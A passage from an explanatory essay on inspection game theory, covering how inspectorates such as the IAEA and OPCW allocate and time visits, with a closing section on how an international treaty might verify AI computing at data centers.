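However, these visits were not weighted like those in the allocation formula, which gives a large site 20 times the coverage of a small one. If the inspector in the 200-site example assigned her 6 visits with equal chances, each site would have 3 percent coverage and a violation at a large site would be worth 3.8, compared with 0.37 for the best violation under the formula. Much of the Gujarat officials' advantage may have come from knowing which plants had the most to hide. The formula can use that knowledge too, by giving those plants a higher g_i.

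The reason to keep some visits random is that a violator can learn what attracts an inspector and avoid it. A factory with an old boiler can't easily stop looking like a polluter, but a state with a secret program can choose its site and control what outsiders see there. Lippitz and Strait analysed short-notice inspections of suspect sites, which depended on a satellite, an intercepted message or some other source to raise suspicion first. They expected most sites in the Soviet Union to face no other inspections under the treaty. A violator who fooled the satellites at one of those sites would therefore avoid inspection as well.

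An inspector can combine the two methods. A medium site in the example needs a 25 percent chance of a visit. Suppose a violation there produces a lead 15 percent of the time and the inspector follows up every lead. She then needs to visit only about 12 percent of the sites without leads, chosen at random. If 5 percent of the honest sites produce false leads, the 20 medium sites need about 3.2 visits a month instead of 5, or about a third fewer.

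The saving disappears if the violator learns to avoid producing leads. His risk of a visit then drops to 12 percent, from random visits alone, and the violation is worth about 0.5 to him. The inspector should therefore base the number of random visits on the leads he can't suppress rather than on how often past violations produced leads.

Random visits can also become predictable without anyone intending it. Avenhaus reports that in 1997 the treasurer of Munich complained that fines from fare dodgers on the city's public transport covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors. In equilibrium the fines should have covered the whole cost. The overall rate of checks was roughly what the theory recommends for Munich's fares and fines, so Avenhaus looked for the cause in how the inspectors carried out the checks. They had not allowed enough for differences in how often, when and for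 how long passengers travel. Regular fare dodgers had also learned to recognise the inspectors and could often avoid them before a check began.

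## When should inspections take place?

After deciding how many visits a site should get, an inspectorate still has to choose the dates. As with the test-ban quotas, if it uses the visits too early, it leaves the rest of the year open to a violator who has counted them, and if it saves them, it leaves the early months open. Dresher's 1962 game addresses this problem, and many later studies of timing have built on it.

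### Three visits in twelve months

Dresher's game has n periods and m inspections, with m smaller than n. The inspectee violates at most once. An inspection detects a violation if and only if both happen in the same period. An undetected violation gives the inspectee 1 and the inspector −1, while a detected one gives the inspectee −b and the inspector b. If the inspectee never violates, both get 0.

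We can solve the game by starting with its last periods. If the inspector has a visit for every remaining period, the inspectee complies and she gets 0. If she has no visits left, he violates and she gets −1. Let v(n, m) be her expected payoff when both play their equilibrium strategies. In every other situation, the first period is a small game with these payoffs to the inspector:

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
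|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | v(n − 1, m − 1) | b |
| Inspector stays away | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

For example, take two months, one visit and b = 1. If the inspector visits in the first month and the inspectee complies, she has no visit left for the second month and gets −1. If she doesn't visit and he complies, she can visit in the second month and gets 0. If he violates in the first month, she gets 1 if she visits and −1 if she doesn't. She visits in the first month with the probability p that gives her the same expected payoff whether he complies or violates, so −p = p − (1 − p). This gives p = 1/3 and v(2, 1) = −1/3. That value is then an entry in the payoff table for three months, and the same calculation is repeated for each number of months up to twelve.

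Von Stengel solved this recursion with a general formula. Let C(n, i) be the number of ways to choose i things out of n, and let s(n, m) be the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m − i) for i from 0 to m. For a single violation,

v(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m) and p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m).

With twelve months, three visits and a penalty equal to the reward, s(12, 3) = 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 and s(11, 2) = 1 + 11 + 55 = 67. The inspector therefore visits in January with probability 67/299, or about 0.22. Her expected payoff is −165/299, or about −0.55. If she stays away in January, the probability of a February visit rises to 0.24. If she visits in January, it falls to 0.16, because she has only two visits left for eleven months.

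The January figure is a little below the 0.25 that an even spread would give. The reason is easier to see with one visit a year, when the inspector chooses each of the first eleven months with probability 1/13 and December with probability 2/13. After a visit in any earlier month, the inspectee knows that the rest of the year is safe, but a December visit leaves no later months to exploit. If b were 0, so that detection only ended the game, every choice of months would be equally likely.

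### Violations the inspector has missed

The recursion assumes that both players know what happened in the previous month, but an inspector who stayed away doesn't know whether the inspectee violated. In Dresher's game her ignorance doesn't matter, because if the inspectee has already violated successfully, he won't do it again and nothing she does later changes her payoff. She can therefore act as if the violation is still to come.

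It is less obvious that this works when the inspectee may violate several times. Von Stengel allows any number of violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft completes a bomb and is worth the most. The game ends when the inspector catches the inspectee, but he keeps what he has already gained. The inspection probabilities are the same as for a single violation. With equal rewards, she visits in January with probability 67/299 whether he plans one violation or nine, although nine would lower her expected payoff from −0.55 to −1.66. Dresher had solved the game both for one violation and for as many as possible. Von Stengel thinks Dresher cannot have calculated the inspection probabilities, because he would have noticed that they are the same in both cases.

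The result requires the penalty for each violation to be the same multiple of its reward, and von Stengel proves that it fails under any other penalty. If the penalty were the same for every theft, the inspector would want to visit more often when the thief needed only one more can, but she couldn't tell when that was. This requirement is a real limitation, because sanctions on a state probably don't grow in proportion to the value of its latest theft.

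### After the last visit

Once the inspector has used her third visit, the inspectee can violate without risk. Von Stengel shows that committing to a plan now gets her compliance only while she has visits left, whereas in the one-site game it got her full compliance. She announces the same probabilities as before, and the inspectee complies until she has made her last visit and then violates. His expected payoff is still 165/299, which is now the probability that she uses up her visits before the year ends.

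The inspector still gains from committing herself, because the inspectee no longer violates while she has visits left. If she loses a fifth as much from a detected violation as from an undetected one, as in the one-site example, commitment cuts her expected loss from 0.80 to 0.55. A heavier penalty also helps a committed inspector. If the penalty b rises from 1 to 4, she can lower the January probability to 0.16 and make her visits last longer, so the chance that they run out early falls to 22 percent.

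No penalty brings that chance down to zero. Krieger and Avenhaus compare a fixed number of inspections with a fixed *average* number, and remark that the fixed number has no deterrent effect. If the inspector instead visits each month with probability 0.25, regardless of earlier visits, she still makes three visits a year on average, but the inspectee never has a safe month. A penalty of three times the gain is then enough to deter him all year. Her budget becomes less predictable, since she makes six or more visits in about one year in twenty and none in about one in thirty.

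### How long a violation goes unnoticed

In Dresher's game, an inspector who arrives a month late finds nothing. But if someone empties a can of plutonium, it stays empty, so the inspector can still discover the missing material on a late visit. The inspector's problem is then the delay between the violation and its detection.

In a model by Diamond, the inspector makes one secret visit during a period of length 1, and a check at the end finds any violation. If the operator knows that she always comes at the midpoint, he can violate at the start or just after her visit, and either way he has half the period before she detects it. Rothenstein and Zamir extended this model to the game with false alarms described earlier.

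A random date does better. A violator who is ready at time t but waits one more day loses a day of undetected violation. Waiting helps him only if the visit falls on that day, because he then escapes it and has the whole remaining time, 1 − t, until the final check. He is indifferent if the probability density of a visit, multiplied by 1 − t, equals 1, so the density must be 1/(1 − t).

This density adds up to 1 at t = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so the inspector never visits later than that, which is around 19 August in a calendar year. The average date of her visit is 1/e, or about 0.37, and this is also the expected delay for a violation that begins on 1 January. The violator is indifferent among all dates up to August, so none of them gives him a longer expected delay. The random visit cuts the delay from 6 months to 4.4.

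To carry out this plan, the inspector picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and visits at time 1 − e^(−u). If u is 0.5, she visits at time 0.39, in late May.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, allow for a probability β that a visit misses the violation. The expected delay becomes e^(−(1 − β)) years. With β = 0.2, it rises from 4.4 to 5.4 months, and the latest date on which the inspector might visit moves from August to July.

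### Visits that the operator can see

An operator usually knows when inspectors are in his plant, because he has to let them in. Suppose he can also start a violation as soon as they leave. His only sensible plans are then to start on 1 January or to wait until the visit is over. If the visit takes place at time t, the first plan gives an expected delay of (1 − β)t + β and the second gives 1 − t. The inspector does best to make these equal, so she visits at t = (1 − β)/(2 − β), and the expected delay is 1/(2 − β).

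With perfect visits, the inspector should come at the midpoint of the year, and the delay is six months. With β = 0.2, she should come around 11 June, and the delay is 6.7 months. She can publish the date in advance without losing anything, because a secret date doesn't help against someone who waits for the visit. This is an exception to the rule that inspections must be unpredictable.

The table gives the expected delay in months for one or two visits between annual checks, from the formulas in Avenhaus and Krieger.

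| Visits | No misses | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, operator cannot react | 4.4 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| One, operator can react | 6.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Two, operator cannot react | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Two, operator can react | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

With perfect instruments, one visit that the operator can't react to works almost as well as two visits that he can react to. Remote monitoring comes close to such a visit if he can't tell when the inspector looks at the data. The first and third rows also apply to an operator who sees every visit but needs so long to prepare that he has to fix the date of his violation at the start of the year. An inspectorate choosing between random and announced dates therefore needs to know how quickly a violator could start.

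### Planning in January or step by step

The inspector does not necessarily gain by reacting to what she finds. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, compared two ways of planning two visits that the operator can see. In January, the inspector can choose both dates, or she can choose only the first and leave the second until she has seen the result of the first visit. Her best dates and both players' expected payoffs were the same either way.

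Without false alarms, it makes sense that the inspector gains nothing by waiting until after the first visit to schedule later ones. If the first visit reveals a violation, the game is over, and if it doesn't, she has learned nothing she could not have planned for in advance. A false alarm does tell her something new, because clearing it up shows that no violation had begun. But the operator then changes how often he violates after the first visit, which cancels her advantage. Avenhaus and Krieger offer this only as a plausible explanation, and suggest that the games may be too simple to show such subtle differences. The result is convenient for an agency that has to book its inspectors months ahead.

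They also conclude that planners can ignore false alarms when choosing dates, which is harder to accept. They argue that false alarms affect the dates only through the probability of a false alarm times the harm to the operator, relative to his gain from violating, and that this number should be very small. In their own numerical example, with β = 0.5, it is 0.1. That could mean a 20 percent risk of an accusation that harms him half as much as a full year of undetected violation would benefit him. False alarms then move the two visits from the beginning of April and July to about 1 March and 17 May. An operator who waits risks a false alarm, so an early violation becomes more attractive and the inspector has to come sooner. Planners should take false alarms into account where accusations do serious damage.

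### Deadlines

All these plans treat each month of delay as equally bad, but with a bomb, detection can come too late. The IAEA bases the deadline on the time a state would need to turn its material into the metal parts of a weapon. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the resulting detection times range from 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium to three months for spent reactor fuel. In a critical-time model, the inspector wins if she detects the violation before the deadline and loses otherwise. For other prohibited work, such as training an AI model, the deadline would depend on how long the work takes.

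Shortening the delay and meeting the deadline can require different plans. Suppose the inspector makes one perfect visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter, the deadline is three months, and both sides choose their dates in January. To shorten the delay, she chooses the three dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, as in the earlier example. To meet the deadline, she gives each date a probability of 1/3.

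| Plan | Longest expected delay | Lowest chance of detection within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise delay (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) | 5.5 months | 17% |
| Meet the deadline (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 6 months | 33% |

Here equal probabilities seem the better choice unless the deadline is meaningless, since they double the worst-case chance of timely detection and add only half a month to the delay. In 2001, Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus studied critical-time models that allow for both misses and false alarms. Avenhaus and Krieger report very general solutions when both players plan in advance, but solutions only for special cases when the players react to each other.

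Dresher's game is also a critical-time model, in which the length of a period is the deadline. A shorter deadline therefore requires more inspections for the same protection. If the inspector has three visits a year and the deadline shrinks from a month to ten days, the year has 36 periods instead of 12. With a penalty equal to the reward, the violator's expected payoff rises from 0.55 to 0.84. A few visits a year can't protect plutonium on that timescale, so an inspectorate needs seals, cameras or inspectors who are always on site.

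Avenhaus and Krieger mostly prefer minimising the delay before detection to meeting a deadline, because governments may take weeks or months to respond to a detected violation, longer than the deadline itself. But a slow response can also be a reason for a stricter deadline. If a state needs three months to convert its material and other governments need two months to act, the inspector has one month to detect the violation.

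### Two plants at Lingen

The European study applied these models to unannounced interim inspections, visits without notice between the annual full checks. One of its two examples is the spent fuel store at the Emsland nuclear power plant in Lingen, Germany. Inspectors from EURATOM, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority, came every three months, and the study considered letting IAEA inspectors join them once or twice a year without saying when.

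That arrangement leaves the IAEA only three possible dates. If the operator can't react, one perfect visit limits the delay to 5.5 months. Five possible dates would lower it to 5.1 months, and being able to choose any day would lower it to 4.4. But separate IAEA visits would add to the operator's burden and make joint work harder, so Avenhaus and Krieger suggest using the feasible date closest to the calculated one.

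The spent fuel sits in heavy casks that inspectors can't open to count the contents, so they check the seals. The study takes 100 casks as typical and assumes that the violator has to break only one seal. An inspector has about two hours in the storage hall and needs about five minutes per seal, so there is time to check 24. Avenhaus and Krieger take β to be 0.24, but by their formula 24 percent is the chance of *detecting* the broken seal, so β, the chance of missing it, should be 0.76.

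This correction changes the plan. With β = 0.24, the inspector would choose at random between the first and second quarterly dates, and the expected delay would be 6.4 months. With β = 0.76, she should always choose the first date; the violator then starts in January, and the expected delay is 9.8 months. Because a visit would miss three violations in four, electronic seals that inspectors can read from outside the hall, which the study also describes, would probably help her more than any choice of dates.

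If the operator can react and the inspector may come on any day, the delay depends only on the total number of seals she checks. The delay is 6.7 months whether she checks 78 seals in one visit or 39 in each of two visits. She should therefore make one long visit if travel is expensive, and two shorter ones if she can't check 78 seals in one day.

The study's other example is a factory in Lingen that turns uranium gas into powder, pellets and finally fuel elements. Inspectors on an interim visit there may find that a sample doesn't match the operator's records. This is an anomaly, and they can establish that material is missing only when they close the annual balance. At the store, by contrast, they can follow up a broken seal immediately by examining the cask. In the models, detection ends the game, so the delays calculated for the factory run only to a first suspicion, and proof may take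 the rest of the year.

### Several plants at once

Germany's policy of storing spent fuel at the reactors led to stores at twelve power plants. According to the study, the IAEA proposed giving each store one full check a year and a 20 percent chance of one random interim inspection. The operator would get 24 hours' notice, and cameras would monitor the store until the inspector arrived.

Twelve stores with a 20 percent chance each would receive an average of 2.4 interim visits a year. For a violator who needs only one store, a 20 percent chance of a perfect visit is about as risky as a certain visit that misses 80 percent of violations. The expected delay is therefore about ten months. It rises to about eleven and a half months if the inspector checks only 24 of 100 seals, compared with twelve months if she makes no interim visits. These figures exclude the cameras, which would have to provide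 most of the early warning.

Spreading visits over several plants helps with Dresher's problem of the last visit. Avenhaus and Krieger usually assume that the operator knows how many visits his plant will get, but they point out that this assumption fails if the inspectorate draws the number at random as part of a larger plan. Suppose the inspectorate could make three visits a month and chose three of the twelve stores afresh each time. Every store would then have a 25 percent chance of a visit each month, whatever had happened there before, and the inspectorate would still make exactly 36 visits a year. A government that controlled all twelve stores could count the visits and know it was safe after the third, but only until the end of the month.

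## How do nuclear and chemical inspectorates choose where to go?

The IAEA's proposal of random visits to the German fuel stores is one that a game theorist might have made, but most decisions about where inspectors go don't come from inspection games. Diplomats wrote some of them into treaties decades ago, and others depend on each year's budget.

### A year of nuclear inspections

The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. The work covered over 1,400 facilities and other locations in 190 states, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian report on the agency's annual statement. That is about two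 verifications per location. In 2023, inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at such locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so fewer than 40 inspectors were on site worldwide on an average day.

The agency spent roughly 150 million euros a year from its regular budget on safeguards in the early 2020s, or about 50,000 euros per verification. Much of this went to laboratories, equipment and headquarters staff.

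The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of material that still needs enrichment or time in a reactor within a year. These goals are a compromise with the budget, since a state that already has plutonium metal could shape it into bomb parts well within the month.

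For decades, how often inspectors visited a facility depended on its type. The agency had criteria for each type, such as power reactors and fuel factories, and applied them the same way in every country. Japan, Canada and West Germany, with their large civilian industries, therefore took up much of its effort, while a country with one or two research reactors saw inspectors rarely. The policy was easy to defend because no government could complain that the agency had singled it out. It also comes close to following the allocation rule, provided that a violation at a given type of plant is worth the same to every state and that the inspector knows about all the plants.

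### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the non-proliferation treaty in 1969. According to a working paper from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a state with the standard agreement accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material", but in practice the agency checked what states had declared. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) trace difficulties in the safeguards system to how the agency adapted it to the treaty from a mid-1960s design, which dealt with particular plants and shipments.

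Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, about twice a year to account for its reactor fuel. They found none missing, but thousands of Iraqis were working on a bomb. The program had grown after Israel destroyed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981. Its main enrichment plant was at Tarmiya, a site Iraq had never declared, and some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The IAEA discovered the extent of the program only after the war, when the UN Security Council gave its teams much wider powers.

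The inspections at Tuwaitha may still have deterred Iraq from using the safeguarded fuel there for a time. Iraq left the fuel alone until after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when it began a rushed plan to extract the highly enriched uranium for a single bomb. Inspectors found the fuel in place that November, and the war stopped the plan. Before the invasion, Iraq behaved much as the theory predicts for a violator who faces some risk at one site and none at another. It may also have had a simpler reason, since the fuel held enough uranium for perhaps one weapon and Iraq wanted an arsenal. Either way, inspectors did not cover Tarmiya, and monthly visits to the reactor fuel would not have changed that.

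The agency's member states responded by approving the model text of the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must report far more, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and may take swabs to check for traces of past work.

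The protocol also bars the agency from checking the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically". The agency can pick places to visit on nuclear sites and at mines without giving a reason, but it needs a question or an inconsistency to resolve before it can visit a centrifuge workshop. It therefore cannot visit workshops at random, and a violator who keeps his paperwork consistent can avoid a visit there. States also do not have to accept the protocol. By June 2025 it was in force in 144 states but not in 47 others with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

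Where the protocol is in force, the agency can try to establish that a state has no undeclared nuclear material. It reached this "broader conclusion" for 75 states in 2025. El Balad reports that for another 63 states with the protocol, the agency could vouch only for the declared material because it had not finished its evaluation.

### Planning by routes to a bomb

After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, planning inspections reactor by reactor made little sense. The International Atomic Energy Agency gradually moved to a plan for each state, based on acquisition paths. A path is a chain of steps that ends in weapons material, such as removing spent fuel from a declared pond and then separating its plutonium in a secret plant.

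The IAEA settled its current procedure in 2024. Analysts first work out the paths open to a state and how long each would take. For secret plants, they use a model facility with standard processing times. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, and the European Commission helped define these. A path that takes two years or less counts as near term, and one that takes five or more counts as long term. Short paths and those that involve sensitive material get a higher detection goal. The analysts then set a target for detecting each step and choose the inspections and other measures that should meet it.

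Suppose the goal for the spent fuel path is a 70 percent chance of detection. If the agency has a 50 percent chance of detecting the removal and a 40 percent chance of detecting the secret plant, and the two chances are independent, the state escapes detection with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which just meets the goal. The agency could also raise the chance of detecting the removal to 60 percent and let the chance of detecting the plant fall to 25 percent, since 0.4 × 0.75 is again 0.3. It can pick whichever mix costs less. If the same secret plant would also serve a second path, effort spent on finding it raises the chance of detection on both paths.

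This resembles the allocation rule, with paths in place of sites. The main difference is that the agency ranks paths by time and sensitivity, and ignores how much a government wants a bomb or fears the consequences. Two states with identical industries and agreements get the same goals even if one has a hostile nuclear neighbour and the other has no enemies, although in the theory they could need very different detection probabilities. The agency leaves out these motives for political reasons. When it presented state-level planning in the early 2010s, Russia and several other members objected that it might treat states differently on subjective grounds. Technical criteria let the IAEA, in its words, "differentiate between States without discrimination".

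The new procedure has had little effect on the number of visits. For almost all the states concerned, the expected number stayed the same or fell, which the IAEA calls consistent with the need to stay within existing resources. This seems more likely to be because the budget influenced the targets than because the old numbers were nearly right. A deterrence calculation would start with the risk of detection that a violator must face, then work out how many visits are needed to produce it.

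By mid-2025 the agency had applied the procedure to 45 states, all of which had already received the broader conclusion. It plans to adapt the procedure for the remaining states later. The first 45 are a sensible place to test it because the agency knows the most about them, but better planning probably matters more in other states.

Game theory has entered official practice mainly through the sampling formula and the 1982 statistical manual. Random selection and surprise visits also agree with the theory, although practical experience might have led to them without it. The 2024 procedure calls for better randomisation, but its goals come from departmental standards and it contains no payoffs. During the 2010s, researchers at the Jülich research center in Germany had proposed adding payoffs by treating path analysis as a game in which the state chooses a path and the agency chooses which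 steps to check.

Most models of when to inspect and how to divide visits among states have not been used in practice. One obstacle is that official documents don't specify everything a modeller needs to know. In their European study, Avenhaus and Krieger counted 36 possible models of surprise inspections, which differ, for example, in whether the operator can react to a visit and whether false alarms occur. They analysed four in detail. They excluded all models in which the inspector plans as she goes along, because an inspectorate would find that hard to organise.

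### A lottery for chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The convention lists known warfare agents and their ingredients, and plants that handle these chemicals have their own inspection rules. Several thousand other plants make ordinary organic chemicals, such as dyes, solvents or drug ingredients, and some could switch to making chemical weapons. A state must declare any such plant site that makes more than 200 tonnes a year, with a lower threshold for certain chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

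Before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected 169 of these sites a year, out of more than 4,000 that were open to inspection, so an average site could expect a visit about once every 25 years. The convention requires the organisation's staff to choose sites at random, for example by computer, with the selection weighted by equitable geographical distribution, what the staff know about each site, and proposals from member states. The members couldn't agree on how the proposals should work, so the OPCW has used only the first two factors.

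The convention also limits how many inspections a country can receive. The combined annual maximum for ordinary plants and those that handle the least restricted listed chemicals is three plus 5 percent of the country's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. The table shows what this means for a single site, assuming that the country receives its maximum and that all its sites are equally likely to be chosen. The last column also assumes, generously, that a visit detects 80 percent of violations.

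| Declared sites in the country | Maximum inspections a year | Chance of a visit to a given site | Penalty needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 5 |
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 15 |
| 340 | 20 | 6% | 20 |
| 1,500 | 20 | 1.3% | 93 |

A government hiding weapons work in an ordinary plant would be safest if its country had a large chemical industry. This conflicts with the allocation rule, under which a site's coverage should depend on what a violation there is worth, not on how many other sites the country has.

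Inspectors could use their limited visits much more effectively if they had better information. If just 100 of the 1,500 sites had equipment suitable for weapons chemicals, and the staff knew which, they could give each of those a 20 percent chance of a visit without exceeding the limit. But the declarations for ordinary plants give only the location, the main activities and broad production ranges, which makes it hard to distinguish a versatile plant from one that can make only a single product.

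Member states have argued for years over how many of these inspections to conduct and where. Western governments and the OPCW's staff wanted more visits to ordinary plants, because modern factories that switch quickly between products seemed the most likely place for a hidden program. China, India, Iran and other developing countries replied that inspections should concentrate on plants that handle listed chemicals. Both positions are claims about where a violator would gain most, but they also match each side's interest, since the disputed plants had multiplied in Asia. The early lottery sent a disproportionate share of visits to countries with few plants. A revised version has been used since 2008 and moved some of those visits to countries with many plants.

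The host also gets at least five days' notice of these inspections, which last no more than 24 hours. A visit of that length may be enough to establish that a plant has no equipment for weapons production, but a clever operator could remove incriminating samples and papers beforehand.

### The inspection that nobody requests

The convention provides challenge inspections for serious suspicions. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The host can shroud equipment and restrict access to some rooms, but must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in other ways. The OPCW's executive council can stop a request as frivolous or abusive only if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours.

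In principle, challenge inspections close the gap that Iraq exploited, but no state is known to have requested one since 1997, even though governments have accused one another of violations. In Syria's case, the OPCW investigated by other means.

A government that requests a challenge inspection bears the diplomatic harm alone, while every member benefits if the inspection exposes a violation. Suppose the government thinks a rival is 30 percent likely to have a secret program, and that an inspection would find convincing evidence of an existing program half the time. The request then has a 15 percent chance of success, so it makes sense only if the government values exposure at nearly seven times the diplomatic harm of asking. A fruitless search would also embarrass the government and give the rival a clean report to cite. The right to challenge may still deter some violations, because a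 violator can't be sure that nobody will use it, but the threat becomes less credible with each year that nobody does.

### Eighteen visits a year

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, in force from February 2011, limited long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year in the other's territory, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places with only non-deployed ones. The quotas that Washington and Moscow had discussed in 1963 were also maximums. The inspectors named the base only after they had landed. At a missile base, they could pick one deployed missile and count its warheads.

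Checking one missile per visit could still expose a violation large enough to matter. Suppose a side had put extra warheads on 10 of every 50 missiles. Each count would have a 20 percent chance of finding an overloaded missile, so ten independent counts would have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, chance of finding at least one. If only 2 in every 50 were overloaded, that chance would fall to about one in three, but most of the military gain would also disappear. After its last inspection of the year, a side would be less safe from detection than the inspectee in Dresher's game, because overloaded missiles would still be there when the next year's inspections began unless it spent time and money unloading them.

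Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The United States declared the refusal a violation and withheld some of its own data in return, but Russia did not reverse its position. The fifteen-year treaty expired on 5 February 2026, nearly six years after inspections stopped.

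### Are the departures mistakes?

An inspectorate can only visit states that have accepted it. If the allocation rule calls for 40 visits to a country that would leave the treaty over more than 20, it is better to make 20. Limits such as the OPCW's may have been needed to get countries with large industries to join, and without those countries the treaty would have covered none of their plants. This is a reason to have some limit, but hardly a reason to set it at 20 for both a country with 400 sites and one with 1,500.

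Equal treatment also protects the inspectorate from pressure by its own members. If officials could send inspectors wherever they felt suspicious, powerful governments would press them to harass rivals and spare friends. A fixed rule is somewhat less efficient but makes such pressure easier to resist. The IAEA loses less efficiency than it might seem, because its equal standards don't require equal numbers of visits. In mid-2025, 99 states with little or no nuclear material had simplified agreements. For 13 of them, an old version of the text suspended the agency's right to do any verification, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about such states. That concession is difficult to justify, and the agency has spent two decades persuading states to give it up.

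The IAEA combines several tasks in one trip and takes account of how close facilities are to each other, which saves on travel costs but can make inspections easier to predict. If inspectors who visit one plant usually drive on to its neighbour the next morning, the neighbour's operator has a night's warning. The agency could make that warning less reliable by sometimes skipping the second visit or reversing the order.

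Cameras and other sensors also save trips. In storage halls for spent fuel, the agency has begun to replace the seals on individual casks with a laser curtain that registers any intrusion. By the end of 2024 it had installed such systems at five facilities in four states. At a hall like the one in Lingen, where an inspector has time to check only a quarter of the seals, a laser curtain would remove that problem.

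Lost access does more harm than any of these compromises. Before the military attacks of June 2025, Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA (2025) reported that it reminded Iran that July of its one-month goal for such material. The IAEA (2026) told its board that it stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026, which left no inspectors covering a country that any sensible allocation would put near the top of the list.

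### Who inspects under existing treaties

For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use this arrangement as one of several models for a future AI treaty. Their analysis came out of a two-day research event that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026.

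The teams at the event used the Centre's existing database rather than coding the treaties themselves. The database covers 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and has a code book from 2024 (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). For each verification mechanism in an agreement, it records who inspects, what the inspection is meant to verify and how much access the inspectors get. The teams used 99 mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties as the source of these mechanisms, while Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues count 31 in *Who Watches?*.

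| | Two-party agreements | Agreements with more parties |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | 61 | 38 |
| The parties inspect each other | 95% | 53% |
| An international body inspects | 5% | 47% |

International bodies used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of parties that inspect each other. Chennery and colleagues also report that these bodies account for 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall.

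The data count treaty clauses, so a right that nobody has used counts as much as one that inspectors use every week. Clauses from the same treaty are also not independent, and with only 21 mechanisms run by international bodies, adding or removing a few could change the ratio for remote monitoring considerably. A separate analysis by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) scores the intensity of verification from six variables, including depth of access and the independence of inspectors, and lets users change the weights to see how the treaties' rankings change. None of these measures gives the probability that a violator would be caught.

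Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international inspectorate for AI with three layers. The first is continuous monitoring of electricity grids, chip exports, cloud computing use and data that companies volunteer. The second is site visits, some prompted by an anomaly or a member's request and others made routinely to the largest facilities. The third is a challenge inspection, which an anomaly in computing activity would trigger automatically. They make the trigger automatic because states have been unwilling to accuse a violator with a powerful protector. Chennery and colleagues would start more modestly, with two-party agreements under which governments oversee AI laboratories, and build the international body over time.

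The automatic trigger commits the inspectorate in advance to following up an alarm, and it removes what has deterred governments from requesting challenge inspections under the chemical convention. It also makes the false alarm rate critical. At the 1 percent rate used earlier, checking 1,000 sites every month would lead to about ten challenge visits a month to compliant sites, and governments would soon want someone to have the power to cancel these visits.

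The other weak point is the choice of routine visits. If only the largest facilities receive them, a violator can use a medium-sized one and concentrate on avoiding anomalies. Adding a few random visits to the other sites, as the OPCW's lottery does for chemical plants, would create some risk of inspection at every site.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with arms control fails in some respects. Senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, against $80,000 to $130,000 for an IAEA or OPCW inspector, and AI changes so fast that inspection procedures would need constant revision. They also argue that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This contrast is weaker for the ordinary plants in the OPCW's lottery, which could make either medicines or weapons. But an inspector at such a plant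 can look for particular equipment and test for particular chemicals, and it is less clear what an inspector in a data center should look for.

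## What could an inspection of a data center detect?

An inspector visiting a data center could count the chips, which would help if a treaty limited their number, but she would learn very little about what they had been computing. The operator could pause a prohibited job when she arrived and resume it after she left. A job that finished a month before her visit would leave no residue for her to swab, whereas if plutonium had been removed from a can a month earlier, she could still find the can empty.

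A visit like this would be about as likely to raise an alarm at a compliant site as at a violating one. If false alarms were rare, detections would be equally rare, and no number of visits would create even the 20 percent risk of detection that deters a violator whose penalty is four times his gain. The inspector needs evidence of past computation, and the kind of evidence depends on the rule being checked.

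### What might a rule prohibit?

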